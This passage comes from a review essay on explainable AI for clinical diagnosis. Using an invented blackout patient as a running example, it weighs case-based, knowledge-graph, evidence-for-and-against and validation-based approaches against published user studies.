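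A more serious limitation is that they only showed people correct predictions. Their stated aim was to convince users that the system was right, and the method searches for a persuasive case supporting the system's answer even when that answer is wrong. If the invented patient had epilepsy and the system answered "syncope", it would still look for the most persuasive past case of syncope. Showing a nearest unlike neighbour helps counter this because the doctor also sees a case with a different diagnosis. Cases near the boundary are also the most likely to contain recording errors, as Cummins and Bridge point out, so the most persuasive precedent may be a patient who was misdiagnosed.

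### The bronchiolitis system

Doyle and his colleagues also tried their approach in a hospital. Their system advised whether to admit babies with bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways in the lungs. This is a decision about care and not a diagnosis, but the explanation works in the same way. Walsh, Doyle and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*, reproduce a sample of the output, which includes these comparisons:

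| Feature | Current patient | Past patient |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Work of breathing after treatment | Same | Improved |
| Oxygen saturation before treatment | 99% | 98% |
| Chest drawing in with each breath, before treatment | None | Moderate |
| Heart rate after treatment | 129 | 129 |

The system recommended admission. According to its supporting text, the past patient was older and had responded better to treatment, but had still been admitted. The text then listed features that weakened the comparison, including the current patient's higher oxygen level and easier breathing before treatment. It also listed a lower heart rate, although the table shows the same rate for both children. It ended with "reasonable confidence" in the recommendation.

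This output is more useful than a precedent alone because it includes the points against the argument. A doctor can see that the past patient was healthier than this child in some ways and sicker in others, so the argument that this child needs admission even more than the past patient did is weaker than it first looks.

Doyle and Cunningham (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, conclude from their clinical evaluation that explanations from past cases made the system more useful to practitioners. Walsh and colleagues examined how far doctors agreed about this. Emergency department clinicians rated the output for 109 children they had treated, and two specialists rated the same output from the records. Agreement between the clinicians and specialists was moderate on the recommendation but only fair or poor on the value of the past case. The specialists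 agreed with each other no better on the more ambiguous material. The clinicians, who were the intended users, consistently scored the system higher than the specialists did.

This is awkward for a method that relies on an expert to define what makes a case convincing. Aryal and Keane report that Doyle and his colleagues had to redefine their scoring halfway through one user test because it didn't match users' assessments. The hospital study also can't show whether the past cases improved anyone's decisions, because the researchers avoided influencing care by holding back each printout until the clinician's next shift.

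The outcome in these records was a doctor's decision whether to admit the child. Walsh and colleagues note that admission can depend on the number of free beds, how far away the family lives and how reliable the parents seem. They mention research linking dirty fingernails in mothers to dehydration in their babies, a detail that few doctors would write in a chart. Two children may therefore look alike in the case base if the fact that decided one child's admission was never recorded. A diagnosis confirmed by later tests is a more reliable outcome than a decision to admit.

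### An experiment with four presentations

Gates, Leake and Wilkerson (2023), in *Cases are King*, tested how the presentation of a past case affects people's opinion of it. They used 85 records of people leaving a pub. Each record listed the person's gender, build, alcohol consumption, last meal and time spent drinking, and whether their blood alcohol was over the driving limit. The researchers analysed responses from the 89 participants who correctly completed all 12 trials.

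In each trial, the participant entered one drinker's details. The program predicted "over" or "under" and gave one of four explanations:

| Presentation | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | The most similar past drinker and that person's result |
| Similarity table | The same past drinker, with a short table of similarities and differences |
| Similarity text | The same past drinker, with the comparison written in sentences |
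| Counterexample | The most similar drinker over the limit and the most similar one under it |

Gates and colleagues chose trials in which about half of the predictions were wrong, and didn't tell participants which ones. After each trial, participants used a five-point scale to rate whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the system's decision and whether it was convincing. They also rated whether they would trust the system's future decisions.

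The counterexample did worst. The similarity table scored about 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than the counterexample on all three ratings. The nearest neighbour alone also scored higher than the counterexample on convincingness and trust, as did the text version on good information and trust. However, the table did not score significantly higher than the nearest neighbour alone, so its benefit is clear only in comparison with the counterexample.

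Gates and colleagues expected the counterexample to help people see where the precedent stopped applying, but they describe its effect as detrimental. That conclusion is hard to accept on these ratings alone, because people should be wary when half the predictions are wrong, and an explanation that lowers their trust may help them. Participants never had to decide whether the drinker was over the limit, so the experiment can't show whether the counterexample helped them spot mistakes. Gates and colleagues also report that, in earlier work by Doyle and his colleagues, unlike neighbours had little effect overall but were useful when people thought the recommendation was incorrect.

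Whether a prediction was correct affected all three ratings. Gates and colleagues think the results suggest lower scores for wrong predictions, but say they can't be certain and leave the question for further study. The similarity of the past case also affected ratings of convincingness and trust. None of the four presentations got a negative average rating, even though the program was wrong about half the time.

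The experiment also varied how the program found its cases. Some participants entered all the details at once, while others answered a series of questions that narrowed the search. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Gates and colleagues find this encouraging for systems whose similarity measures are hard to inspect, because people may still feel that such a system has explained itself well. But the example with the weights suggests that a user could be just as satisfied with a precedent that a badly chosen weight had put at the top of the list.

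Most participants had a scientific or technical background, and over a third said they could write AI code. The subject was also familiar, since nearly everyone knows that drinking more alcohol makes a person more likely to be over the limit. Gates and colleagues think that experts in a more difficult field might make better use of a counterexample.

### Showing how patients are alike

In medicine the comparison is usually harder. Lamy suggests that an explanation might consist of 5 to 50 similar patients. But the hospital teams that choose breast cancer treatments have about three minutes for each patient, which is too little time to read 50 records. Lamy, Sekar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for breast cancer*, therefore designed a display that summarises the similarities in two pictures.

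One picture shows the new patient at the centre of a target, with past patients placed further out the more they differ from the new patient. Each past patient's colour shows which treatment they had. Reducing many features to two dimensions always distorts some distances, so the program keeps the distances from the new patient accurate and lets those between past patients be distorted.

The other picture shows what the patients have in common. Each past patient is a column, and closer matches get wider columns. Boxes stretch across the columns of patients who share a characteristic, such as a tumour of a certain size. The taller the box, the better the characteristic separates the treatments among these patients. If the new patient shares the characteristic, the box has the colours of the treatments those past patients received, and otherwise it is grey. The doctor can look for the dominant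 colour, or ignore a box that seems medically irrelevant.

A program can make the same choice by calculating which colour dominates. On three public datasets of breast cancer patients, Lamy and colleagues found this method about as accurate as ordinary nearest-neighbour classification. The display therefore shows the comparison that leads to the answer, but doctors need training to read it.

The 11 clinicians rated the display's usefulness at 3.7 out of 5 on average. They noticed that the most similar patients were sometimes quite unlike the new one because the database had too few cases. A poor closest match is still useful, because it shows the doctor that the hospital has little experience of such patients. A path through a knowledge graph would not show this. Lamy also warns that the treatments in the database are the ones doctors chose in the past, which were not necessarily the best.

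### Why the shared features matter

A display can make a similarity obvious without explaining its medical importance. *MED-COPILOT* (2026) describes a system that shows similar patient records and highlights their symptoms and diagnoses in yellow or red. The colour depends on how closely each item's meaning matches the doctor's description of the new patient, so a symptom in red is a close match but not necessarily strong evidence for the diagnosis.

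A feature that two patients share can make the predicted outcome less likely, a point Gates and colleagues credit to McSherry. If the invented patient had jerked for a long time, a past case of syncope with prolonged jerking would get a higher similarity score. But prolonged jerking suggests epilepsy, so the doctor should not treat that shared feature as a reason to diagnose syncope. The past case shows only that syncope can occur with prolonged jerking.

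People seem to want this missing reason. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, asked 15 people to choose between two explanations of loan decisions. One explanation was that an applicant would have got the loan even if they had asked for $65,000. The other also included the reason, which was the applicant's fair credit score. Participants chose the fuller version as the more useful feedback for a customer 69% of the time for accepted loans and 80% of the time for refused ones. The study didn't test whether it helped them understand the decision any better.

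The program found the extra reason by measuring how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction as the loan amount rose. A similar method might find that a blackout model still answers syncope when the jerking lasts longer because the patient recovered quickly. But the doctor would need medical knowledge from elsewhere to understand why confusion after a blackout suggests epilepsy.

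## Two other views: use both sources, or rely on tested performance

Some people want a diagnostic system to show both expert knowledge and past cases because they think each makes up for what the other lacks. An expert can explain why confusion after a blackout suggests epilepsy, and a case base can show how many past patients who recovered quickly had fainted. Doctors already combine the two when they compare a patient with typical cases and rule out alternatives.

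Other people doubt that a second explanation helps if neither is reliable. They would rather tell the doctor how well the system did in tests.

### Designs that combine knowledge and cases

For the invented 24-year-old, a combined explanation might state that people usually recover quickly from a faint because lying flat restores blood flow to the brain. It might add that 45 of 50 past patients with the same findings had syncope. Developers have built several systems that use both kinds of source, but these usually show the user a less complete explanation.

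*Beyond Traditional Diagnostics* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents KPI, which predicts a disease from a patient's own account of their symptoms and details such as age. A language model turns trusted descriptions of diseases into a graph of triples, each made of two terms and the link between them. Software then merges links that mean the same thing, such as "leads to" and "results in". KPI gives each disease a prototype, a list of numbers that represents it. The prototype starts from the disease's links in the graph and is adjusted by training on past patients. KPI converts a new patient's account into numbers and predicts the disease with the closest prototype.

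After making a prediction, KPI takes the part of the graph within two links of the predicted disease and scores its contents for relevance to the patient. A language model then has to explain the prediction in under 50 words. The user reads this text but doesn't see the past patients whose records helped produce the prediction.

The expert knowledge improved most predictions. In the lung cancer category, KPI ranked the right disease first for 89% of patients, compared with 80% when the prototypes started from random numbers. For coronary heart disease, the random start did slightly better. Four physicians also rated 60 of the explanations. Their average scores, out of 5, were 4.3 for medical soundness, 4.1 for fit with the patient's account and 4.2 for clarity.

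High ratings don't show that a reader could spot a wrong prediction. In one published example, the patient complained of a stuffy nose, cough, sore throat, fever and phlegm. KPI predicted pneumonia, and its explanation cited a link to chronic lung disease, which the printed complaint doesn't mention. Google's Gemini, a general-purpose language model, predicted a cold. KPI's explanation gave no reason for preferring pneumonia to a cold. It was unlikely to give one, because KPI searches the graph only around the disease it has already predicted.

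In *MKG-CARE*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) store the past cases inside the graph. Their system diagnoses diseases from medical images, and its graph links each stored image to a disease and to signs that clinical experts identified in it. For a new image, the system retrieves similar stored images, stopping where the similarity drops sharply. It makes a first prediction, runs each retrieved image through the same model, and uses those results to adjust the prediction.

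A retrieved case's weight is its similarity multiplied by the model's confidence about it. A case with a similarity of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9 gets 0.81, while an equally similar case with a confidence of 0.5 gets 0.45. Xu and colleagues show the retrieved images with their signs and both numbers, so a reader can see which case changed the answer. However, the confidence is in the model's own prediction for the old case, even though the database already holds that case's diagnosis. An old case that the model confidently misdiagnosed could therefore count heavily towards the wrong disease.

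The graph also records only which signs and which disease go with each image. It doesn't explain why a sign suggests the disease.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, their system was more accurate than 12 other models on all five sets of images. The adjustment from retrieved cases contributed little. Without it, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 83.6% on images of the digestive tract and from 58.8% to 58.0% on images of the retina. The best weight for retrieved cases was 10% for one set of skin images and 40% for the retinal images. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the display helped doctors.

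An earlier design uses cases that experts have already written up. Miyachi, Ishii and Torigoe (2024), in *Evidence-based XAI of clinical decision support systems for differential diagnosis*, trained a neural network to rank possible diseases, using cases from textbooks and medical journals. When a doctor wants evidence, a nearest-neighbour program approximates the network's ranking. It tries every number of neighbours from 1 to 10 and keeps the number that gives the closest match. The doctor sees the neighbouring cases, each linked to its source.

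One stored case describes a patient with a painful, swollen leg. It includes the diagnosis, a skin infection called cellulitis, along with a blood clot as another possibility to check for and a list of recommended tests. The doctor gets both a precedent and expert advice. The stand-in's agreement with the network was 0.88, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.84 for the best fixed number of neighbours. Miyachi and colleagues measured this agreement and the accuracy of the rankings, but not whether the cases helped doctors.

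Published cases can't show how often a pattern held, because authors choose them to teach something or to report something unusual. Fifty ordinary records from one hospital would be better for that purpose, even without any commentary.

### When the graph and the cases disagree

Suppose the graph supports syncope for the 24-year-old, but the patients in 7 of the 10 nearest cases had epileptic seizures. The doctor can't tell from this alone which source is right, but can look for the cause of the disagreement.

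The case base might contain an unusual number of epilepsy cases. If it came from an epilepsy clinic where 70% of patients had epilepsy, about seven of ten patients chosen at random would have it, so finding seven among the ten neighbours would be no evidence that this patient does. If only 20% of patients in the case base had epilepsy, seven would be far more than the two expected by chance. A doctor therefore needs to know the overall proportion as well as the count.

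The similarity measure could also be flawed. If most of the seven patients had jerked but then stayed confused for a long time, the developers have probably given jerking too much weight. Or the graph might lack an important link. Perhaps all seven had gone without sleep before their attacks, as this patient had, and nobody had added lack of sleep to the graph.

Sometimes both sources are sound and the patient is hard to diagnose. The doctor should then be less sure of syncope and look for information that could settle the diagnosis, such as an account from someone who saw the jerks.

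Even when the graph and the cases agree, they may not be independent reasons for a diagnosis. If both favour syncope mainly because the patient recovered quickly, an error in the recorded recovery time would undermine both.

A combined system can also hide a disagreement when its search for an explanation starts from the answer, as it does in both designs. KPI would look for links around syncope once it had predicted syncope. The stand-in that Miyachi and colleagues built would choose the number of neighbours that best matched the network's ranking.

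Conflicting explanations may not trouble clinicians much. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care and showed them a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw two lists, produced by different methods, of the three factors that contributed most to the warning. For one patient, the first list began with the vital sign that later triggered the alarm and the second list left it out. For the other, both lists included the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently.

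Participants were not very concerned about the disagreements as long as the warning was accurate. One senior doctor pointed out that clinicians often reach the same conclusion from different evidence. A senior nurse would take a warning seriously even if it was poorly explained, and would then examine the patient to find out what was wrong. But three participants saw ambiguous factors as a problem, and one of them thought information that seemed out of context could make them less certain.

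We can learn little from these interviews about the conflict between syncope and seizure. Both warnings were correct, and the two lists gave competing reasons for the same warning. The invented patient's doctor, however, has reasons for two different diagnoses and doesn't know whether the system's answer is right. Clinicians who tolerate a poor explanation when the answer is accurate still need a way to know that the answer is accurate. Rahman and colleagues call for research on predictions that are plausible but conflict with what the clinician expected.

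### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed an approach called evaluative AI, which he and his colleagues tested in an experiment. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes the approach as one in which the system doesn't have to recommend anything. The user chooses a hypothesis, such as epilepsy, and the system gives the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that this would help prevent both over-reliance and under-reliance, because people often fixate on one answer without considering others.

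Under this approach, the doctor would see any disagreement between the graph and the cases. The quick recovery would count for syncope, the seven seizure patients would count against it, and the doctor would decide how much each mattered.

Le and colleagues calculate the evidence with a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log(*P*(finding, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ *P*(finding, if it is false))

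A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 90% of patients with syncope recover within a minute, compared with 30% of patients with other blackouts. The ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm, the weight, is about 1.1, so quick recovery supports syncope. If 30% of patients with syncope jerk, compared with 60% of the others, the ratio is 0.5 and the weight is about −0.7. The weights add up to about 0.4, so the two findings together multiply the odds of syncope by 1.5. Adding the weights assumes that the findings are independent once the diagnosis is known.

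This method is another way to use both sources. Past records supply the percentages, and an expert can multiply each weight by a number for its medical importance. Le and colleagues give the example of dense hair in a photograph of a skin lesion. Hair might correlate with a diagnosis in the records, but a clinician who knows it is irrelevant can give it an importance of zero.

Their main experiment asked 302 members of the public to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the houses. Participants saw one of three displays:

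| Display | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for and against all three prices, with no prediction | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People who saw evidence about every price agreed with far fewer wrong predictions than people who saw a recommendation, but they also rejected somewhat more correct ones. Both groups took about the same time. The people who saw evidence made better judgements overall, on a score that rewards being confident when right and unsure when wrong.

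Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a system is right 90 times out of 100 and people behave as they did in the experiment. Replacing the recommendation with evidence about every option would lead them to follow about 2 fewer wrong answers and reject about 6 more right ones. If both mistakes were equally harmful, the change would do more good than harm only if the system was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. In medicine they often aren't, since missing a dangerous heart rhythm is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

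Showing people evidence for and against each option can still mislead them. In a smaller experiment, Le and colleagues asked participants to write down their reasons. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the true price was high.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested two-sided explanations that a language model had written. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from an AI model, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. There were 25 people in each of five groups, which saw different explanations:

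| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements that were correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the model's written reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |

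False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lowest when people saw arguments on both sides. It was highest among people who saw no explanation, so Palod and colleagues' figures contradict their conclusion that the other explanations increased it.

The acceptance rates are more informative. An argument for the answer made people more willing to accept it whether it was right or wrong. Arguments on both sides also helped people accept right answers, though by less, and led them to accept fewer wrong ones, which is what a doctor would want. However, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 54.2% to 46.9%, a difference of about 7 judgements out of roughly 100, which could easily be due to chance.

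Two-sided explanations and the full reasoning produced the same share of correct judgements. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more of the right answers, while those who saw both sides rejected more of the wrong ones. Two-sided explanations worked best when participants thought they might be able to solve the problem with more time. These participants may be the closest match to a doctor who knows the subject but is unsure about a particular patient. Among people who said they couldn't solve the problem at all, the full reasoning did slightly better.

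Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the two-sided one 72%, although the one-sided argument led them to accept the largest number of wrong answers. This is a reason to be cautious about the physicians' high ratings of KPI's explanations.

The experiment tested arguing both sides, but none of the arguments came from an expert knowledge graph or a case base. An argument against syncope that cites a real seizure patient might be more useful than one a language model composes on request, but that needs testing.

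### The case for tested performance

The remaining view is that the effort spent on explaining a diagnostic AI's advice should go into testing its accuracy instead. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus. They identify London (2019) as the leading advocate of putting accuracy first.

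London points out that doctors often can't say exactly how a disease develops or why a treatment works, so opaque decisions are already common in medicine. Other writers in the review note that doctors prescribe paracetamol and the diabetes drug metformin without fully understanding how they work. Doctors use these drugs because tests showed that they help. London thinks rigorous testing is often a better guide than a theory about why something ought to work. He adds that choosing a less accurate diagnostic tool, even one that is easier to understand, leads to avoidable illness and death.

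This argument challenges the causal path. Even if the account of blood pooling in the legs is good physiology, the system's record on previous patients could be a better reason to believe or doubt its answer. Ghassemi and colleagues similarly concluded in 2021 that explanations of single answers are too unreliable to depend on, and that trust should rest on validation, meaning thorough testing on patients whose diagnoses are known.

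Critics reply that a test result may not hold in another hospital. One program for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the images unusable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that clear information about how developers trained and tested a system can reveal such problems. They add that a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee that a system will work elsewhere.

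A doctor can also compare the patient with the people in the test. In the study of the blackout classifier, the patients with syncope were typically much older than 24, which is a good reason to be careful about applying the classifier's overall accuracy to the invented patient. The doctor can see this without knowing how the classifier works.

Some clinicians already work this way. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a US hospital that used a machine-learning system to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages organs. None of them fully understood the system. Some wrongly believed it just checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds. The clinicians didn't think knowing the system's logic in a particular case would change their decisions, and they had little time to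 look at its display of the most important factors.

They came to trust the system by watching how it behaved with different patients, and through colleagues' recommendations and studies of its performance. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled the doctor's own.

But they didn't rely on validation alone. They examined the patient and followed their own judgement when they disagreed with the system. One said that the system "can't help you with what it can't see". The developers had made it wait for a sign of organ damage before sending an alert, so clinicians usually had something to check at the bedside. The developers had also worked closely with the staff, and Henry and colleagues think this may have made staff more receptive. A system that predicted sepsis before any symptoms appeared would give clinicians much less to check, and several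 had concerns about acting on alerts that early.

### Finding the wrong answer

Clinicians can't tell from a system's average accuracy which of its recommendations are wrong. Across five hospitals, clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. This may be a good result, since fewer than 20% of patients flagged by similar rule-based alerts elsewhere had sepsis. But a clinician who knows the figure still has to work out which flagged patients have sepsis.

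The doctor with the blackout classifier has the same problem, because an answer of "syncope" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. A system could help narrow down which answers are wrong by stating its confidence in each one. However, Palod and colleagues describe an earlier study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores improved people's trust but not their decisions. Participants couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when both had the same confidence score.

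Developers could also report accuracy for a narrower group, such as patients under 30 who jerked briefly. As the group narrows, the figure becomes more relevant to this patient and more like an explanation from similar cases, but it is based on fewer people. The small test of the blackout classifier may have included hardly anyone like the 24-year-old.

People who favour validation can accept all this and still doubt that explanations solve the problem. An explanation helps a doctor spot wrong answers only if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong. The causal path from standing to fainting would look just as neat for a patient who had actually had a seizure. But a note that nobody had counted the jerks, or a close match with a patient who turned out to have epilepsy, would at least give the doctor something to investigate.

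## Whether the explanation shows how the system reached its answer

An explanation is more likely to reveal faulty reasoning if it is faithful, meaning that it shows how the system reached its answer. Basing an explanation on expert knowledge or past cases doesn't guarantee that it is faithful. A list of rules is faithful if those rules produced the answer, as they did in MYCIN, and a list of similar patients is faithful if the system made its diagnosis by comparing patients. But a developer can attach either list to a model that worked in some other way.

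Some systems give explanations that are only partly faithful to how they reached their answers. The CKG engine's traces list the rules it applied, but its reasoner's boundary between patients with and without a disease doesn't come from a medical rule. DR.KNOWS gives a language model paths from a knowledge graph, but the model can answer without using them.

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, use Sørmo and colleagues' 2005 distinction between transparency, which means showing how a system reached its answer, and justification, which means showing why the answer is a good one. The account of blood pooling in the legs helps to justify "syncope" however the system reached that diagnosis, but it provides transparency only if the system used it.

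Some researchers use "faithfulness" to mean something closer to justification. In *Towards Explainable Diagnosis*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a knowledge base of explanations and required several independent medical sources to support each one. They call this faithfulness. In their example, a draft explanation gave poorly controlled high blood pressure as the cause of a patient's dizziness. The system rejected the draft after a further search found that the patient's blood pressure drugs could be the cause. This is a sensible check on the medicine, but it doesn't test whether an explanation describes what produced a diagnosis. A hospital buying a system with "faithful" explanations should ask the seller what the word means.

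### Explanations built separately on purpose

Some designers have deliberately separated the explanation from the reasoning. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, thought existing explanations did little more than trace a program's detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained the program better than its users. They argued that a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information the program never used.

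REX was a prototype built to test an approach called reconstructive explanation. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Diez, 2004) describes how it worked. The expert system solved the problem and produced clues about its reasoning. REX filtered these clues, then searched its own store of knowledge for concepts that would justify the ones it kept. Another part of the program turned the result into ordinary language. According to Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, REX's store was completely separate from the expert system's knowledge, and REX used it to build a causal chain from the patient's data (or other input) to a conclusion that the expert system had already reached.

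For the invented 24-year-old, an expert system might reach "syncope" through dozens of small rules about timing, posture and recovery. A reconstructive explainer could replace these rules with a short chain of reasoning from standing for a long time to a lack of blood in the brain. The doctor would probably find this easier to follow. Lacave and Diez note that it was very hard to get a coherent argument from MYCIN when it had chained many rules together.

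Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, defends the method by pointing out that human experts do the same. They can't remember every step they took, so they fill the gaps with other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. He thinks this may be partly why their explanations are good. He also suggests that reconstruction could catch mistakes. If a program has learned a rule from experience, trying to justify the rule independently might reveal exceptions the program had missed.

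If the expert system reached "syncope" through a faulty rule, an explainer that searches for a sensible route to syncope may well find one, and the doctor won't see the fault. The clues from the original reasoning reduce this problem but don't remove it. Wick proposes substituting a second, more understandable approach when the program's own strategy is too complicated for the user. That seems reasonable if the doctor knows about the substitution, but a doctor who takes the explanation for a record of the program's reasoning will be misled.

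Barzilay and colleagues make the more practical objection that REX has to repeat much of the expert system's work. In their alternative, the expert system fills in a simpler description of the problem while it reasons. They tried this with a program that recommends security measures for software. One of its relations connected a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it prevents that damage, and whatever could defeat it. The simpler description kept only the defence and the damage. The reader loses some detail, but the explanation comes from the same run of the program as the answer.

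### Language models with evidence from a graph

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*, tested what language models do with links from a knowledge graph. Most of the questions were about drugs, but each required both a fact about the patient and a link already recorded in the graph, as a diagnosis might.

One question was whether an antibiotic, vancomycin, was contraindicated (inadvisable) for an 83-year-old woman in intensive care. Her blood tests showed severe kidney impairment, but her record listed no diagnoses. The graph listed kidney disease as a contraindication for the drug. The model gave "yes" a probability of about 1% with neither piece of information, 3% with the blood tests alone, 0.2% with the graph's list alone and 65% with both.

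In a larger test, the model saw five drugs for each of 1,244 patients and had to pick the one that the graph connected to the patient's condition. Du and colleagues then tampered with the graph's links:

| What the model received | Picked the right drug |
|---|---|
| Neither the additional patient data nor the graph's links | 29.3% |
| Both | 57.5% |
| Both, with the key link deleted | 29.9% |
| Both, with another drug's links in place of the right drug's | 23.7% |
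| Both, with the links shuffled among the five drugs | 18.5% |

Guessing would get 20% right. Deleting a single link removed nearly all the benefit, so the model's answers depended on that link, at least on average.

The model's explanations were a less reliable guide to what mattered. Du and colleagues examined them in an earlier version of the test, in which the model picked the right drug 46.1% of the time. Of the links it cited, 79.5% existed in the graph, but only 16.5% of its outputs reproduced the exact path to the answer. Most of its correct answers therefore lacked the supporting path. A doctor who looked up a cited link would usually find it in the graph, and might wrongly think this confirmed the model's reasoning.

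Du and colleagues also removed the provenance labels, and the model did slightly better, picking the right drug 49.2% of the time. Its explanations could no longer identify their sources, so they scored zero for citing the right evidence. The model didn't need the labels to answer. A label lets a doctor look up a link, but it doesn't show that the model used that link.

When Du and colleagues deleted the key link in this version, the model gave the exact path in only 0.1% of outputs. Reassuringly, it rarely filled the gap from memory.

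A separate audit used records from a study of Alzheimer's disease. The model saw the links for one drug at a time, which may have made the task easier. In 57 questions where the drug was contraindicated, it cited the decisive link 53 times. After Du and colleagues deleted that link, the model's score for separating contraindicated drugs from the others fell from 0.86 to 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It never cited the deleted link, but it still cited another genuine link in 48 of the 57 cases and none in the other 9.

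Showing the doctor everything the software retrieved wouldn't solve this. In another test, the right answer to 1,199 questions was yes. The software retrieved the necessary path for all but 4 of them, but the model still answered no to 442 questions for which it had been given the path. In those cases, a product that displayed the path as its explanation would show the doctor evidence that the model had failed to use.

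A model can also faithfully use a link that is wrong. The graph listed the blood thinner fondaparinux as contraindicated for a dangerous reaction to heparin, another blood thinner, although doctors commonly use fondaparinux to treat that reaction. The model followed links that conflicted with doctors' prescribing about as readily as links that agreed with it.

### Liedeker's study of blackouts

Developers sometimes edit a model's reasons so that they make more sense to doctors. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) did this in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, which covered the same three diagnoses as the invented patient's. Their model was a Bayesian network, which represents how risk factors, diseases and symptoms affect each other's probabilities. It learned these probabilities from 32 German outpatient letters and the reports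 of 300 patients whom Wardrope and colleagues had studied.

Software produced three types of explanation from the model, each built from pairs of findings. These examples come from one patient with syncope:

| Type | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Findings that support the diagnosis | The attacks happen only when the patient is standing or walking, and lying down can help |
| Counterfactual | Changes that would make each of the other diagnoses most likely | An epileptic seizure would be most likely if the brain recording showed activity specific to epilepsy and the attacks didn't start only when the patient was standing or walking |
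| Exclusion | Reasons to rule out each of the other diagnoses | The patient has no known psychiatric history and no uncoordinated movements, so a psychogenic seizure is unlikely |

For the attribution type, a program called LIME varied the patient's details and measured which ones affected the prediction most. Liedeker and colleagues took the top two. If medical experts had not listed one of these as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a lower-ranked detail that the experts had listed.

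Replacing reasons this way makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful. If the model relied mainly on the invented patient's age, and age wasn't on the experts' list, the doctor would instead read about a symptom that was on it. An odd reason is useful to a doctor because it can be a sign that the answer is wrong. Liedeker and colleagues don't report how often they replaced a reason, and nobody rated the unedited explanations, so the effect on the ratings is unknown.

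Eight physicians from epilepsy departments at two hospitals read ten real cases: four epileptic seizures, three cases of syncope and three psychogenic seizures. For each case, they gave their own diagnosis and explanation, then rated the three generated explanations from 1 to 5. They judged whether each explanation was comprehensible, plausible and complete, and whether they would use a similar one with a colleague. They were not asked whether an explanation described the model accurately, and they had no way of knowing.

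The physicians rated the attribution explanations the most comprehensible and the most plausible, but only moderately complete. They found the other two types less complete. In most cases, they wouldn't have used any of the three with a colleague. The cases were fairly easy for these specialists, who all chose the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten, so the study can't show whether the explanations would have improved a decision.

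In their own explanations, the physicians most often called the case typical of its diagnosis. Ruling out the alternatives was the next most common approach, and listing symptoms came third. They often combined these, for example by describing a typical seizure and adding that nothing pointed to another diagnosis. Calling a case typical resembles comparing it with past patients, and none of the generated explanations included such a comparison.

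Oddly, they rated the exclusion explanations low, even though they often ruled out alternatives themselves. The content of these explanations may be one reason. For the patient in the table, the exclusion explanation included the claim that the attacks had no clear triggers, but one physician listed triggers among the reasons for diagnosing syncope.

In later interviews, the physicians complained that they hadn't been told how uncertain the prediction was or how reliable the explanations were. They were therefore unsure whether to trust the explanations, and said they wouldn't use them in practice. They also disliked seeing the same types of argument for simple and difficult cases. Some wanted more information, such as graphics or statistics about other patients, but others thought this could be overwhelming.

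### The objection to explaining with cases

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues that developers shouldn't explain a model with similar cases unless it is a nearest-neighbour classifier or something like one. In those systems, the cited cases produced the answer, so the explanation is sound, meaning that everything in it is true. Dodge thinks that explaining any other model this way misleads people about how it works. Few developers use nearest-neighbour classifiers. In a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a site that runs data science competitions, the method didn't have its own category, and only 3.3% of the answers fell under "other".

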